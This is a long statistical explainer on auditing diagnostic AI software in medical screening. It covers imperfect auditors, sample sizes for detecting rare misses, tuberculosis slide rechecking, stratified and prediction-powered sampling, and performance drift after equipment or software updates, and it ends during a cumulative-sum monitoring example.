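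In a real example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive on a rapid HIV test, a rate of 5.3 per cent. Correcting for the test's errors lowered this to 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of the uncertainty arose because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

The formula also requires the auditors to be as accurate on the audited cases as on the seeded cases used to measure their accuracy. This is unlikely if the seeded cases show typical disease, because the software has already caught most of the easy cases and those it missed are probably harder for people too. When misses are rare, arbitration is usually a better use of the auditors' time than more seeding, because it removes false flags one by one and finds patients to recall.

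### Estimating accuracy from several imperfect readings

Latent-class estimation is a way to estimate how accurate the readers are without knowing any of the correct answers. It treats each patient's true condition as a hidden variable that affects every reading. With three readers, each case produces one of eight combinations of positive and negative results. The method estimates seven unknowns, the prevalence and each reader's sensitivity and specificity, by finding the values that best reproduce how often each combination occurs. Because the shares of the eight combinations must add up to 100 per cent, they supply seven independent numbers, just enough to solve for the unknowns.

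The simplest latent class model assumes that readers' errors are independent among patients with the same true condition. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, point out that this assumption often fails because mild disease is hard for every test to detect.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that 200 of 1,000 diseased patients have lesions too faint for anyone to see, and that three readers each independently detect 90 per cent of the other 800. The 200 produce the same readings as healthy patients, so the model counts them as healthy. It estimates that 800 patients have the disease and that each reader has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, when the true figure is about 72 per cent. The model fits the data perfectly, so no check of its fit can reveal the mistake.

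Statistical checks are also unreliable in less extreme cases. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 sets of results from four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed independence typically overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests by about 9 percentage points. The usual checks identified the correlated pair in only 10 to 12 per cent of cases and wrongly pointed to the other two tests in 50 to 65 per cent.

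Keddie and colleagues recommend models that allow for correlated errors even when researchers are unsure whether a correlation exists, because the loss of precision is small. But their simulations included one test whose errors were independent of the others, and an auditor whose readers all look at the same photograph has no such test. The auditor must also choose a form of correlation, and *Latent Class Analysis* warns that researchers can rarely tell which form is right with ten or fewer tests. It suggests obtaining a definitive diagnosis for some patients, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

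*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* notes that the tests must also all measure the same condition. If three people read the same image, their answers may reflect whether the image looks diseased rather than whether the patient is ill.

### Blind spots that software shares with its auditors

If the people who label the training images routinely overlook a certain kind of lesion, they label images of it as normal, and the software learns to do the same. Auditors who learnt to read images in the same way will then agree with the software.

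Suppose 6 of the 10 misses in the example are of this kind. The auditors flag these six no more often than healthy cases, and they detect 90 per cent of the other four. They now raise about 244 flags, and the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an estimate of about 4 misses instead of 10. Seeded cases chosen by similar experts are unlikely to reveal the problem, because they would not include the overlooked lesion. An arbiter, a larger panel or a latent-class model would not help either if everyone involved overlooks the same lesion.

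Buzingo, Sanders and colleagues (2003), in *Systematic restaining of sputum smears for quality control is useful in Burundi*, restained slides and found mistakes that the original readers and the auditors had both made. Their laboratory first re-read 1,014 slides blind, and its head settled the disagreements. They then restained the slides and repeated the process.

| Original result | Slides | Judged wrong before restaining | Judged wrong after restaining |
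|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 825 | 10 | 34 |
| Positive or scanty | 189 | 59 | 13 |

Before restaining, both levels of checkers overlooked most of the positives that the original technicians had missed, because poor staining hid the bacilli from them too. Restaining did not fully solve this problem, because the laboratory used the same cold method as the local centres. When the researchers sent 346 of the slides to Bangladesh for hot staining, readers there found five more missed positives. The researchers always used the hot stain last, so they could not prove that it was better.

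For software, changing the evidence means using more than the original image. A second photograph from the same camera may be no more useful than repeating the same stain.

### Disease that only the software detects

The 59 supposed false positives in Burundi show the reverse problem. Most of the technicians who reported them had seen real bacilli, which faded before the checkers looked. Without restaining, the programme would have retrained staff for a mistake they had not made, while the faulty staining continued.

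Software could be in the same position if it detects early disease that no clinician can see. Suppose 100 of the 39,050 patients whom the imaginary programme records as false alarms have such disease. The audit would count 100 correct results as errors. The hospital might then raise the software's threshold to reduce false alarms, and the software would clear some of these patients. The next audit would show an improvement, because the auditors could not see the new misses either.

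The Stop TB Partnership has a rule for auditors who perform worse than the people they check. If the laboratories under one auditor detect more of the confirmed positives than the auditor does, the programme discards all of that auditor's results and either replaces the auditor or reduces their workload. The rule works as long as a better reader exists. If the software outperforms every available reader, the auditor needs evidence that does not depend on reading the image.

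When the software and the experts disagree, later diagnoses can help show which was right. The auditor can follow patients the software called positive and the experts called healthy, and compare them with similar patients both called healthy. If 30 in 1,000 of the first group develop the disease within two years, compared with 5 in 1,000 of the second, the software probably detected something that the experts could not. The comparison is fair only if both groups have the same follow-up and the doctors making the later diagnoses do not know the software's result. Otherwise, a positive result may lead to more tests, and the extra tests alone could produce more diagnoses.

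## How many cases an audit must sample

Misses are rare in good software, so only a large random sample is likely to contain any. In the imaginary programme, the software clears 60,000 patients a year and misses 50 of them, or one in 1,200. An auditor who re-reads 600 randomly chosen cleared cases should expect to find half a miss on average. Each case has a 1,199 in 1,200 chance of not being a miss, so the chance that the auditor finds none is (1,199/1,200)^600, or 61 per cent.

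If a faulty update then doubles the number of misses to 100 a year, the auditor should expect one miss in 600 re-reads, but will still find none 37 per cent of the time. Finding exactly one miss is hardly more informative, because this happens in 30 per cent of audits at the old rate and 37 per cent at the new one.

These calculations and those that follow assume an auditor who detects every miss and never flags a healthy patient. Auditors make mistakes, so real audits need larger samples.

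### Detecting a rise in the miss rate

To detect a rise in the miss rate, the auditor decides in advance how many cleared cases to re-read and how many misses will trigger an alarm. The audit can still produce a false alarm when the rate has not changed, or fail to detect a real rise. Researchers commonly allow a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and require an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, which they call 80 per cent power.

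The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible number of misses. If the sample should contain λ misses on average, then:

chance of exactly k misses = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

For each threshold, the auditor finds the smallest sample that would reach it 80 per cent of the time at the doubled rate, then checks the false-alarm rate, which is how often the same sample would reach the threshold at the old rate. A threshold of 14 misses requires about 10,200 re-reads, but its false-alarm rate is 5.2 per cent, just over the limit. A threshold of 15 requires about 10,900 re-reads and has a false-alarm rate of 4.4 per cent. That sample contains 9 misses on average at the old rate and 18 at the doubled rate.

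The auditor would therefore have to re-read 18 per cent of the year's cleared cases. A common shortcut, which replaces the Poisson distribution with a bell curve, gives a sample of about 9,600 cases. With that sample, an auditor who kept false alarms below 5 per cent would detect the doubling only 73 per cent of the time.

The required sample depends heavily on the size of the rise:

| Change in the miss rate | Cleared cases to re-read | Misses that raise the alarm |
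|---|---|---|
| Rises by half, to one in 800 | About 36,000 | 40 |
| Doubles, to one in 600 | About 10,900 | 15 |
| Triples, to one in 400 | About 3,600 | 7 |

A small service may have too few patients to detect a rise in its miss rate reliably. If it clears 10,000 a year at the same miss rate, it could not reliably detect a doubling of that rate within the year, even by re-reading every case.

The table also assumes that the auditor already knows the old miss rate and tests only once. An auditor who has to estimate the old rate would need more than 20,000 re-reads from before the change and as many from after it. An auditor who repeats the test every month will have more false alarms.

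### When an audit finds no misses

An audit that finds no misses still limits how high the miss rate could plausibly be. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding no misses in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives about 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three. An auditor who finds no misses in such a sample can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

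With 600 cases, the upper limit is one in 200. The imaginary programme could then have missed up to 300 cases among the 60,000 it cleared. Since it detects 950 patients with the disease, its sensitivity could be as low as 76 per cent. A hospital could truthfully report "no errors in 600 audited cases" even if its software missed nearly a quarter of patients with the disease.

An audit would need 3,600 re-reads without a miss to show that the miss rate is below one in 1,200. Software with a true miss rate of one in 1,200 would pass this test only 5 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing, the software would need to miss no more than about one cleared patient in 16,000.

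The limit rises if the auditor finds any misses. With one miss it is about 4.7 ÷ n, and with two it is about 6.3 ÷ n. One miss in 600 cases is therefore compatible with a miss rate as high as one in 127.

### Measuring sensitivity

An auditor may want to measure the software's sensitivity instead of checking whether the miss rate has changed. The usual formula for the number of diseased patients is:

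n = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

The factor 1.96 corresponds to a 95 per cent confidence interval. For a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a margin of 3 percentage points, the formula gives 203 diseased patients. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, the auditor would need a random sample of about 20,300 patients to find them. The software called 40 per cent of this sample positive, and clinicians have already examined those patients, which leaves about 12,200 cleared cases to re-read.

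Narrowing the margin of error requires many more patients, because the sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. Reducing it from 3 percentage points to 1 would take about 1,825 diseased patients, or 182,500 patients in all, which is nearly two years of the programme's work.

### Lot quality assurance sampling

Tuberculosis programmes cannot recheck samples of this size from every laboratory, so they test only whether each laboratory's performance is acceptable. They use lot quality assurance sampling, which manufacturers developed to judge batches of goods, or lots. An inspector accepts a lot if a sample from it contains no more than a set number of defects. For smears, the lot is all the slides that a laboratory calls negative in a year, and the defects are missed positives.

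Under the smear guidelines from CDC and APHL, a programme first sets the lowest sensitivity it will accept. The guidelines recommend 75 to 85 per cent, measured against the controllers who recheck the slides. The range is low because it includes scanty slides.

The programme then converts this sensitivity into the share of negative results that are wrong, which the guidelines call the critical value. Suppose a laboratory reads 1,000 slides and calls 100 of them positive, all correctly. If its sensitivity is 80 per cent, there were 125 positive slides, and the 25 it missed are among the 900 it called negative. The critical value is 25 out of 900, or 2.78 per cent.

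Finally, the programme sets the acceptance number, the largest number of errors that a passing sample may contain. The guidelines recommend zero because that gives the smallest sample. In a simplified case with a very large number of negative slides, 2.78 per cent of the negatives from a laboratory with a sensitivity of 80 per cent would be errors. A sample of about 107 negatives would then have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error, since (1 − 0.0278)^107 is about 5 per cent.

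The guidelines' own table adjusts for the size of the laboratory and adds positive slides in their usual proportion. These are some of its annual sample sizes for a sensitivity of 80 per cent and an acceptance number of zero:

| Negative slides a year | 5% of slides positive | 10% positive | 20% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 107 | 72 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 96 | 49 |
| 5,000 | 208 | 103 | 50 |
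| 50,000 | 216 | 104 | 51 |

The sample size depends mainly on how common errors are, so a laboratory with 50,000 negative slides needs to recheck hardly more of them than one with 1,000. When positive slides are more common, the laboratory can recheck fewer negatives, because missing a fifth of its positives then leaves more errors among them.

The table's samples are slightly too small for the stated confidence. A sample of 96 slides from a laboratory with 1,000 negatives contains about 86 negatives. By exact calculation, it has a 92 per cent chance of including an error at the critical value, not the stated 95 per cent.

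Stricter standards require larger samples. For the same laboratory, the sample rises from 96 to 131 slides if the programme raises the required sensitivity from 80 to 85 per cent, and to 203 if it raises it to 90 per cent. If the programme keeps the standard at 80 per cent but allows one error, it needs 160 slides.

### What a pass or a fail means

A pass is evidence that the laboratory's sensitivity is at least 80 per cent relative to the controllers'. The laboratory may still miss nearly one positive slide in five, and more if the controllers miss the same slides.

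A fail is weaker evidence than it appears. With the sample of 96 slides, a laboratory with 90 per cent sensitivity would fail about two times in three, and one with 95 per cent sensitivity about two times in five. The guidelines therefore treat a single error only as a warning.

Selvakumar and colleagues assessed 12 Indian microscopy centres with 96 slides each. Five centres had no errors. The other seven would have failed under a strict acceptance number of zero, but the researchers inferred a systematic problem in only the two that had made major errors. Both were minor centres with single-eyepiece microscopes and no supervision. A separate check of 20 slides a month from each centre also identified one of these two.

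Zero is a poor acceptance number for software with rare misses. To rule out a miss rate of one in 600, the imaginary programme could re-read about 1,800 cleared cases and fail the software for a single miss. But software at its normal rate of one in 1,200 would fail 78 per cent of these audits. The earlier rule of 10,900 re-reads with an alarm at 15 misses is also lot quality assurance sampling, with an acceptance number of 14. This larger acceptance number lets the rule distinguish the normal rate from the doubled one.

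### Sampling more where misses are likely

An auditor can find more misses with the same number of re-reads by focusing on the cleared cases with the highest numerical scores from the software, because these are the cases it came closest to classifying as positive.

Suppose that 80 per cent of the imaginary programme's misses are in the highest-scoring tenth of its cleared cases:

| Cleared cases | Number | Misses | Miss rate |
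|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring tenth | 6,000 | 40 | One in 150 |
| All others | 54,000 | 10 | One in 5,400 |

If the auditor uses all 600 re-reads on the highest-scoring tenth, the expected number of misses rises from 0.5 to 4, and the chance of finding none falls from 61 per cent to 2 per cent. Detecting a doubling of the miss rate within this group would take about 1,360 re-reads instead of 10,900.

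However, an auditor who looks only there cannot find confident errors, the missed cases that the software scored low. If a new camera caused the software to score 50 more diseased patients a year near zero, misses would double but the audit would show no change. As in any targeted review, the auditor therefore also needs to re-read a random sample of the other 54,000 cases.

Sampling each group at its own rate is called stratified sampling. To estimate the total number of misses, the auditor weights each sampled case by the number of cases it represents. If the auditor re-reads 600 cases from each group, each sampled case represents 10 cases in the highest-scoring tenth and 90 in the larger group.

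With these samples, the auditor might find four misses in the first group and none in the second, for an estimated total of 40. A single miss in the second group would add 90 to the estimate, and even with none, by the rule of three, there could be up to 270 misses among the 54,000. The auditor would have found several patients to recall but would still know little about the total number of misses.

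When misses are rare and every re-read costs the same, the auditor can estimate the total number of misses most precisely by allocating re-reads to each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the square root of its miss rate. Here, 40 per cent of the re-reads should go to the highest-scoring tenth and 60 per cent to the rest. With 1,200 re-reads, the estimate would have a standard error of about 35 misses, compared with 50 for a simple random sample, which would need twice as many re-reads to match this precision. Stratified sampling therefore helps an auditor find misses much more than it helps estimate their total.

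### Stratified rechecking in Peru

Ten laboratories in Lima, Peru, tried stratified sampling with tuberculosis slides for two years. Few of their routine diagnostic slides were positive, so an ordinary sample would have contained few errors. Each year the auditors randomly drew 60 slides from each laboratory, 36 from patients already on treatment and 24 from people with suspected tuberculosis. Checkers then re-read the slides blind.

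| Type of slide | Slides rechecked | False negatives found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up during treatment | 720 | 25 | 3.5% |
| Diagnosis | 480 | 3 | 0.6% |

The follow-up slides produced almost six times as many errors per slide, and they helped the auditors identify laboratories with poor sensitivity. Three laboratories failed to exceed 65 per cent sensitivity in the first year and eight in the second. Only one clearly improved. The others apparently did not because their technicians had too much work, and the audit did not bring them more staff.

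To calculate an overall error rate, the auditors would need to weight each group by its share of the laboratory's routine work. Together, the two groups have 28 errors in 1,200 slides, or 2.3 per cent. If follow-up slides made up a fifth of routine work, the weighted rate would be about 1.2 per cent. Errors on follow-up slides may also have different causes from those on diagnostic slides, so a laboratory that improves on one may not improve on the other.

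### Combining machine labels with expert labels

A second program can label every case, but it makes more mistakes than experts, who can label only a few. Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, uses the program's labels for a first estimate, then corrects for the program's average error using expert labels on a random sample of cases.

Suppose a screening service wants to know what share of its images are blurred. A program labels 25 per cent of 10,000 images as blurred. Experts and the program then both label another 500 images. The program labels 125 of these as blurred, and the experts label 100. The program's rate is 5 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 20 per cent. If the program's and the experts' labels differed on 35 of the 500 images, this estimate would be about as precise as one based on 1,040 expert labels alone.

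The method saves much less when the auditor is looking for rare misses, and can even increase the number of expert labels needed. In the earlier example of a disagreement audit, a second algorithm flagged 3,000 of the imaginary programme's 60,000 cleared cases, including 20 of the 50 misses. Its 2,980 false flags add far more random variation than its 20 correct flags remove. An auditor who used the algorithm's labels in this way would need about 57 times as many expert labels as a simple random sample needs for the same precision.

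*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved version that multiplies the program's predictions by an adjustable weight, which prevents them from making the estimate less precise than expert labels alone. But with the second algorithm in the example, the best weight would be only about 0.6 per cent and would save about 0.2 per cent of the expert labels. To save more, the auditor would need predictions that track the misses much more closely.

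### Choosing which cases the experts label

Ordinary prediction-powered inference draws the expert sample at random. Active statistical inference instead gives each case its own chance of selection, which is higher where the program's prediction is likely to be wrong. This resembles stratified sampling with a separate rate for every case. The estimate is the average, over all cases, of:

f + (y − f) × s ÷ π

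Here f is the program's prediction, y is the expert's label, π is the chance that the auditor selects the case for an expert, and s is 1 if the auditor selects it and 0 otherwise. For an unselected case, the formula uses the prediction alone. For a selected case that had a one in 20 chance of selection, the formula multiplies the difference between the label and the prediction by 20, because the case also represents 19 similar ones that no expert saw. The errors cancel out on average even if the predictions are poor, provided that every case has some chance of selection and the auditor records that chance correctly.

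Brawand and colleagues extend this approach to several programs with different costs and strengths. For each case, their method selects which programs to run and sets the weight of each prediction and the probability of sending the case to an expert. These choices are made to give the most precise estimate possible within a fixed budget.

They tested the method on simulated data and three healthcare tasks, and compared it with active statistical inference using a single program:

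| Healthcare task | Reduction in the width of the confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Checking AI summaries of laboratory results against patients' records | About 10% at the budget where the two single-program methods performed equally |
| Estimating how common an underactive thyroid is | Up to about 40% at the lowest budget, about 20% at the highest |
| Checking statements in AI accounts of hospital stays | About 15% at the lowest budgets, almost none at high ones |

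The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a 10 per cent reduction in width is equivalent to collecting roughly a quarter more labels, and a 40 per cent reduction is equivalent to collecting nearly three times as many. These savings are relative to a method that already chooses which cases to label, so savings over simple random sampling could be larger.

None of the three tasks involved finding rare misses in medical images, so the results may not carry over to autonomous diagnostic software. The method also needs an initial set of cases that experts have fully labelled, to learn where the programs tend to be wrong, and the budgets in the experiments did not include this set. An auditor who has to pay for it will save less, especially since the set would need to be very large to contain more than a few misses.

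The mathematics also holds only if the cases come independently from one unchanging population. Brawand and colleagues warn that drift can invalidate the method's estimates of the programs' errors, and that poor estimates can lead it to sample some patient groups too much or too little. They recommend checking the estimates separately for each group. They also cite an earlier method that mixes active with uniform sampling when the error estimates are unreliable. Keeping some random re-reads in every part of the imaginary programme serves the same purpose.

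### Cases from the same site

The calculations so far treat every case as independent, but cases from the same clinic share cameras, staff and a local population. If an auditor has already seen 49 cases from a clinic with a badly adjusted camera, the fiftieth adds less information than a case from somewhere else. Statisticians measure the similarity with the intracluster correlation, which is 0 if cases from the same site are no more alike than cases from different sites, and 1 if they are identical. The required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

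design effect = 1 + (cases per site − 1) × correlation

With 50 cases per site and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. An audit that needed 203 independent diseased patients to measure sensitivity would need about 700, from 14 sites. For a sensitivity of 95 per cent, a correlation of 0.05 means that individual sites typically differ from the average by about five percentage points.

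Spreading the sample over more sites reduces the number of patients needed. With 10 diseased patients per site, the design effect falls to 1.45, and 294 patients would be enough. Adding patients at the same few sites helps much less because, at this correlation, 20 sites can never provide more information than 400 independent patients, however many cases the auditor reads at each.

Clustering increases the required sample when the auditor visits some sites to draw conclusions about others, as a national regulator or a maker with hundreds of customers might do. It does not if the auditor draws cases at random from the whole programme and only wants to know about that programme. For misses among cleared cases, the auditor should estimate the correlation within sites from real data. At a miss rate of one in 1,200, a correlation of 0.05 would mean that a few sites accounted for most of the misses.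 The auditor would then need to find those sites, and an average over all sites would not identify them.

### Subgroups and the English eye-software study

A system can also perform well on average but poorly in one group of patients. To measure sensitivity to within 3 percentage points in one ethnic group, the auditor needs 203 diseased patients from that group. If the group makes up 17 per cent of patients and 1 per cent of them have the disease, a random sample of the whole programme would need about 119,000 patients. Sampling only from the group reduces this to 20,300, if the records reliably show who belongs to it.

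Subgroup comparisons can require very large samples. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, a 2025 study by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, covered more than 200,000 eye-screening visits in North East London. The researchers invited the makers of 25 products to take part, and eight agreed. The researchers ran those eight products on the same images and compared the results with the final human grades.

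The researchers based their sample size on proliferative retinopathy, the rarest and most serious form of retinopathy, in which fragile new blood vessels grow in the eye. They expected the software to detect at least 90 per cent of these cases. They wanted the lower ends of the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the detection rate in the three main ethnic groups (White, Black and South Asian) to be within one percentage point of one another, and calculated that this would take 200,000 visits. Of the 201,438 visits they analysed, 1,978 (about 1 per cent) involved proliferative retinopathy.

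For proliferative retinopathy, the products' sensitivities ranged from 95.8 to 99.5 per cent, with no systematic differences between ethnic groups. Sensitivity varied more for referable disease, which includes milder retinopathy with damage to the central retina. One product, DRISTi, detected 91.0 per cent of referable cases in White patients and 83.9 per cent in Black patients. An audit with 203 patients with referable disease from each group would detect a gap of that size only about 58 per cent of the time. It would need about 340 from each group to detect the gap 80 per cent of the time.

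Even 200,000 visits included too few cases for precise estimates in some subgroups. Human first graders referred 88.5 per cent of patients aged 75 or over who had active proliferative retinopathy, with a confidence interval of 79.9 to 94.3 per cent. They referred every patient under 30 with the condition, but there were so few that the lower limit was 92.5 per cent. The visits came from 126,365 people, some of whom attended more than once. Repeat visits by the same person are not fully independent, so intervals that treat them as independent may be slightly too narrow.

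Comparing many subgroups raises the risk of finding differences that are due to chance. If an auditor tests 20 independent subgroups and allows a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. The auditor can name the most important subgroups before the audit and apply a stricter test to the others, but a stricter test needs more cases to detect the same difference.

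The choice of target disease affects the required sample just as much. According to figures from Rudnicka and colleagues, EyeArt cleared 103,767 visits, including about 440 with referable retinopathy and about 12 with proliferative retinopathy. Under the same rule as for the imaginary programme, an auditor would need about 2,100 re-reads to detect a doubling of the referable misses and about 78,000 to detect a doubling of the proliferative misses. The second figure is more than the roughly 52,000 visits that EyeArt would clear there in a year.

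## Detecting drift over time

An audit measures a tool's accuracy during the weeks or months in which the auditor collected the cases. The result can become out of date because of drift, which is a change after deployment in the patients, images, software, definition of the disease or way staff use the tool. Some changes, such as a software update, have a known date, while others build up over years without anyone deciding on them.

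### Five kinds of drift

| What changes | Must accuracy change? | Audit most likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Patient mix | No, but the miss rate among cleared cases changes with prevalence | Blinded re-reading of a random sample |
| Image capture | No, but it can change sharply | Blinded re-reading of cases from the affected machines |
| Software version | No | Panel test of both versions |
| Disease definition | Yes, if the software clears patients whom the new definition counts as diseased | Blinded re-reading under the new definition |
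| Use by staff | No, but patients can be missed even if it stays the same | Follow-up of later outcomes |

Misses rise with prevalence even if the software stays the same. If prevalence in the imaginary programme rose from 1 to 2 per cent, the software would miss 100 patients a year instead of 50, and an auditor who re-read only cleared cases might blame the software. The auditor could find the real cause in clinicians' records, because confirmed cases among flagged patients would also double, from 950 to 1,900. Sensitivity would fall only if the mix of disease also changed, for example if a publicity campaign brought in more people with early disease.

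A new definition of a disease can immediately change the software's accuracy without changing any of its outputs. Suppose the software flags 950 of the 1,000 patients a year who have the disease, and a guideline then adds a milder stage that another 500 patients have. The software flags 200 of these and clears 300, so misses rise from 50 to 350 and sensitivity falls from 95 per cent to 77 per cent. The share of all patients flagged stays at 40 per cent, and the score on a test panel labelled under the old definition does not change either. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists new clinical guidelines and new disease variants among the causes of this kind of drift.

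Staff can also start to use the tool differently. If a clinic began photographing only the eye that bothered the patient, and the software accepted this, it would read each photograph as accurately as before but miss disease in the other eye. Auditors could detect this problem by counting photographs per patient or checking patients' later histories, but not by re-reading the photographs.

### A mammography upgrade in Scotland

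An upgrade to X-ray equipment can change the results of diagnostic software even when the software stays the same. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* describes a case in the Grampian region of Scotland. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial product for detecting breast cancer, on the mammograms from 55,916 screening visits between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia's results did not affect the women's care.

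All five X-ray units were the same make and model, but on four of them the share of women whom Mia would have recalled jumped, each at a different time. The image headers, which hold the technical data stored with each picture, showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the units' own software:

| Monthly recall rate | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
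| First human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

Because the upgrades happened at different times, a change in the women who attended is an unlikely explanation. The human readers' recall rates stayed in much the same range, so they did not reveal the problem.

Mia's maker, Kheiron, dealt with the shift by setting a threshold of 0.27 for images taken before the upgrade and 0.43 for images taken after it. There were so few cancers from after the upgrade that Kheiron needed 35 extra cases to set the second threshold reliably. With both thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13.0 per cent of women and found 91.4 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected.

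In a service where software clears patients, extra recalls mainly take up clinicians' time, but a shift towards fewer recalls would send women with cancer home. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied another product to 22,673 Swiss mammograms, using the same threshold for three types of machine. The product flagged 23.5 per cent of images from Siemens machines, 22.7 per cent from GE machines and only 5.0 per cent from Philips machines. Sensitivity was 90.5 per cent on Siemens and GE and 65.7 per cent on Philips.

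A lower threshold for the Philips images raised sensitivity to 77.1 per cent, still the lowest of the three. These figures are rough, because only 35 of the women examined on Philips machines had cancer. The study also compared machines side by side rather than before and after a change, but it suggests what could happen if a clinic switched machine types and kept the old threshold.

Changes to equipment are common. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026), Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues collected header data from 498 British mammography systems and found between two and seven versions of the operating software in use for each model. They did not test whether these differences affected diagnostic software. An auditor can use the same kind of header data to find out when each machine changed and compare the diagnostic software's results before and after.

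### New versions of tuberculosis software

Updates to the diagnostic software can also change its scores. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, ran two versions of a tuberculosis product on the same X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. Sputum tests had found tuberculosis in 280 of them. The median score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.35 with the old version to 0.61 with the new one.

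| Version and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People flagged for a sputum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| New version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| New version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

If a programme installed the new version and kept the old threshold, it would test 570 more people to find 17 more cases. That is about 34 tests for each extra case, compared with about 6 per case under the old version. With the higher threshold, the two versions performed almost identically.

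The exact figures may not apply to routine screening. Everyone in the study had already been selected for a sputum test, usually because a radiologist had seen signs of tuberculosis, so the study included fewer normal X-rays than routine screening would. The comparison between versions is more reliable because both analyzed the same images.

Earlier studies found a similar problem with CAD4TB, another tuberculosis product. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* reported that a threshold of 60 gave version 6 a sensitivity of 92 per cent, but gave version 7 a different sensitivity. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, also urged caution over thresholds when the software changes. But Codlin and colleagues say that makers have given programmes little guidance on adjusting thresholds.

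### Signals that need no right answers

The share of patients flagged is easy to monitor because nobody has to establish who is ill. The imaginary programme examines about 1,923 patients a week and flags 40 per cent of them. Chance typically moves the weekly figure by about 1.1 percentage points. A change of 4 points would occur by chance in about one week in 3,000, so one week of data is enough to detect it. Auditors can monitor the average score, the share of unreadable images and the patients' ages in the same way.

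A change in the flag rate does not show whether accuracy has changed. A rise to 44 per cent could mean more false alarms, more detected disease or both. A steady flag rate does not prove that the software is safe. If misses doubled from 50 to 100 a year, the software would flag about one fewer patient each week, while chance alone typically moves the weekly count by about 21. Detecting the doubling therefore requires the correct diagnosis for at least some of the cases the software cleared.

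Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's software in the background at two London breast screening services in late 2023 and early 2024, with initial thresholds based on data from 2016 (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). After about two weeks, the software was flagging 11.3 per cent of women for recall at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 per cent for the first human readers. The researchers wanted the software to exceed the human rate by no more than 2 percentage points, so they made the thresholds stricter. The software's recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10.0 per cent.

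The drift had lowered the software's specificity at the old threshold but had not measurably weakened its ranking of cases. Kelly and colleagues measured the ranking with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen cancer higher than a randomly chosen healthy case. The AUC was 0.98, the same as in an earlier test. However, this result is based on 73 cancers that the screening itself detected, so it cannot show whether the software had begun to miss cancers that the human readers also missed.

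A new threshold also largely corrected the shifts in Grampian and Ho Chi Minh City, but not the poor results on the Philips machines. These examples don't show how often such an alarm means a real loss of accuracy, because they were noticed through large, visible shifts. To measure that, a service would have to run the alarm alongside a regular audit that checks results against known correct answers, and count both false alarms and missed losses of accuracy.

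### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Testing every week raises the risk of a false alarm, just as testing many subgroups does. If each weekly test used new data and had a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93 per cent.

Repeatedly testing all the data collected so far raises the false-alarm rate less than repeated independent tests would, because each week's total includes the previous weeks. Even so, with a standard test of whether an average has changed, five evenly spaced tests raise the rate from 5 to about 14 per cent, and 50 raise it to about 32 per cent. This happens because the running average fluctuates by chance, and the auditor stops the first time it crosses the limit, even if it would soon have come back. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues,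 2026) points out that an auditor who keeps testing indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

One remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and use a stricter limit for each one. This is awkward for a service that will run for years, so auditors can instead use methods designed for continuous monitoring.

### The cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations until they become convincing. To detect a rise, the auditor updates the sum after each period:

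S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ₀ − k)

Here x_t is the latest value, μ₀ is the normal value, and k is an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from building up. The sum starts at zero and can't go below it. The chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit, h.

Suppose the auditor of the imaginary programme tracks the weekly flag rate with μ₀ = 40, k = 1 and h = 3, all in percentage points. From week 3, the true flag rate is 42 per cent:

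| Week | Flag rate | Change to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.6% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 39.2% | −1.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 42.3% | +1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 41.4% | +0.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 41.8% | +0.8 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 42.2% | +1.2 | 3.7 (alarm) |

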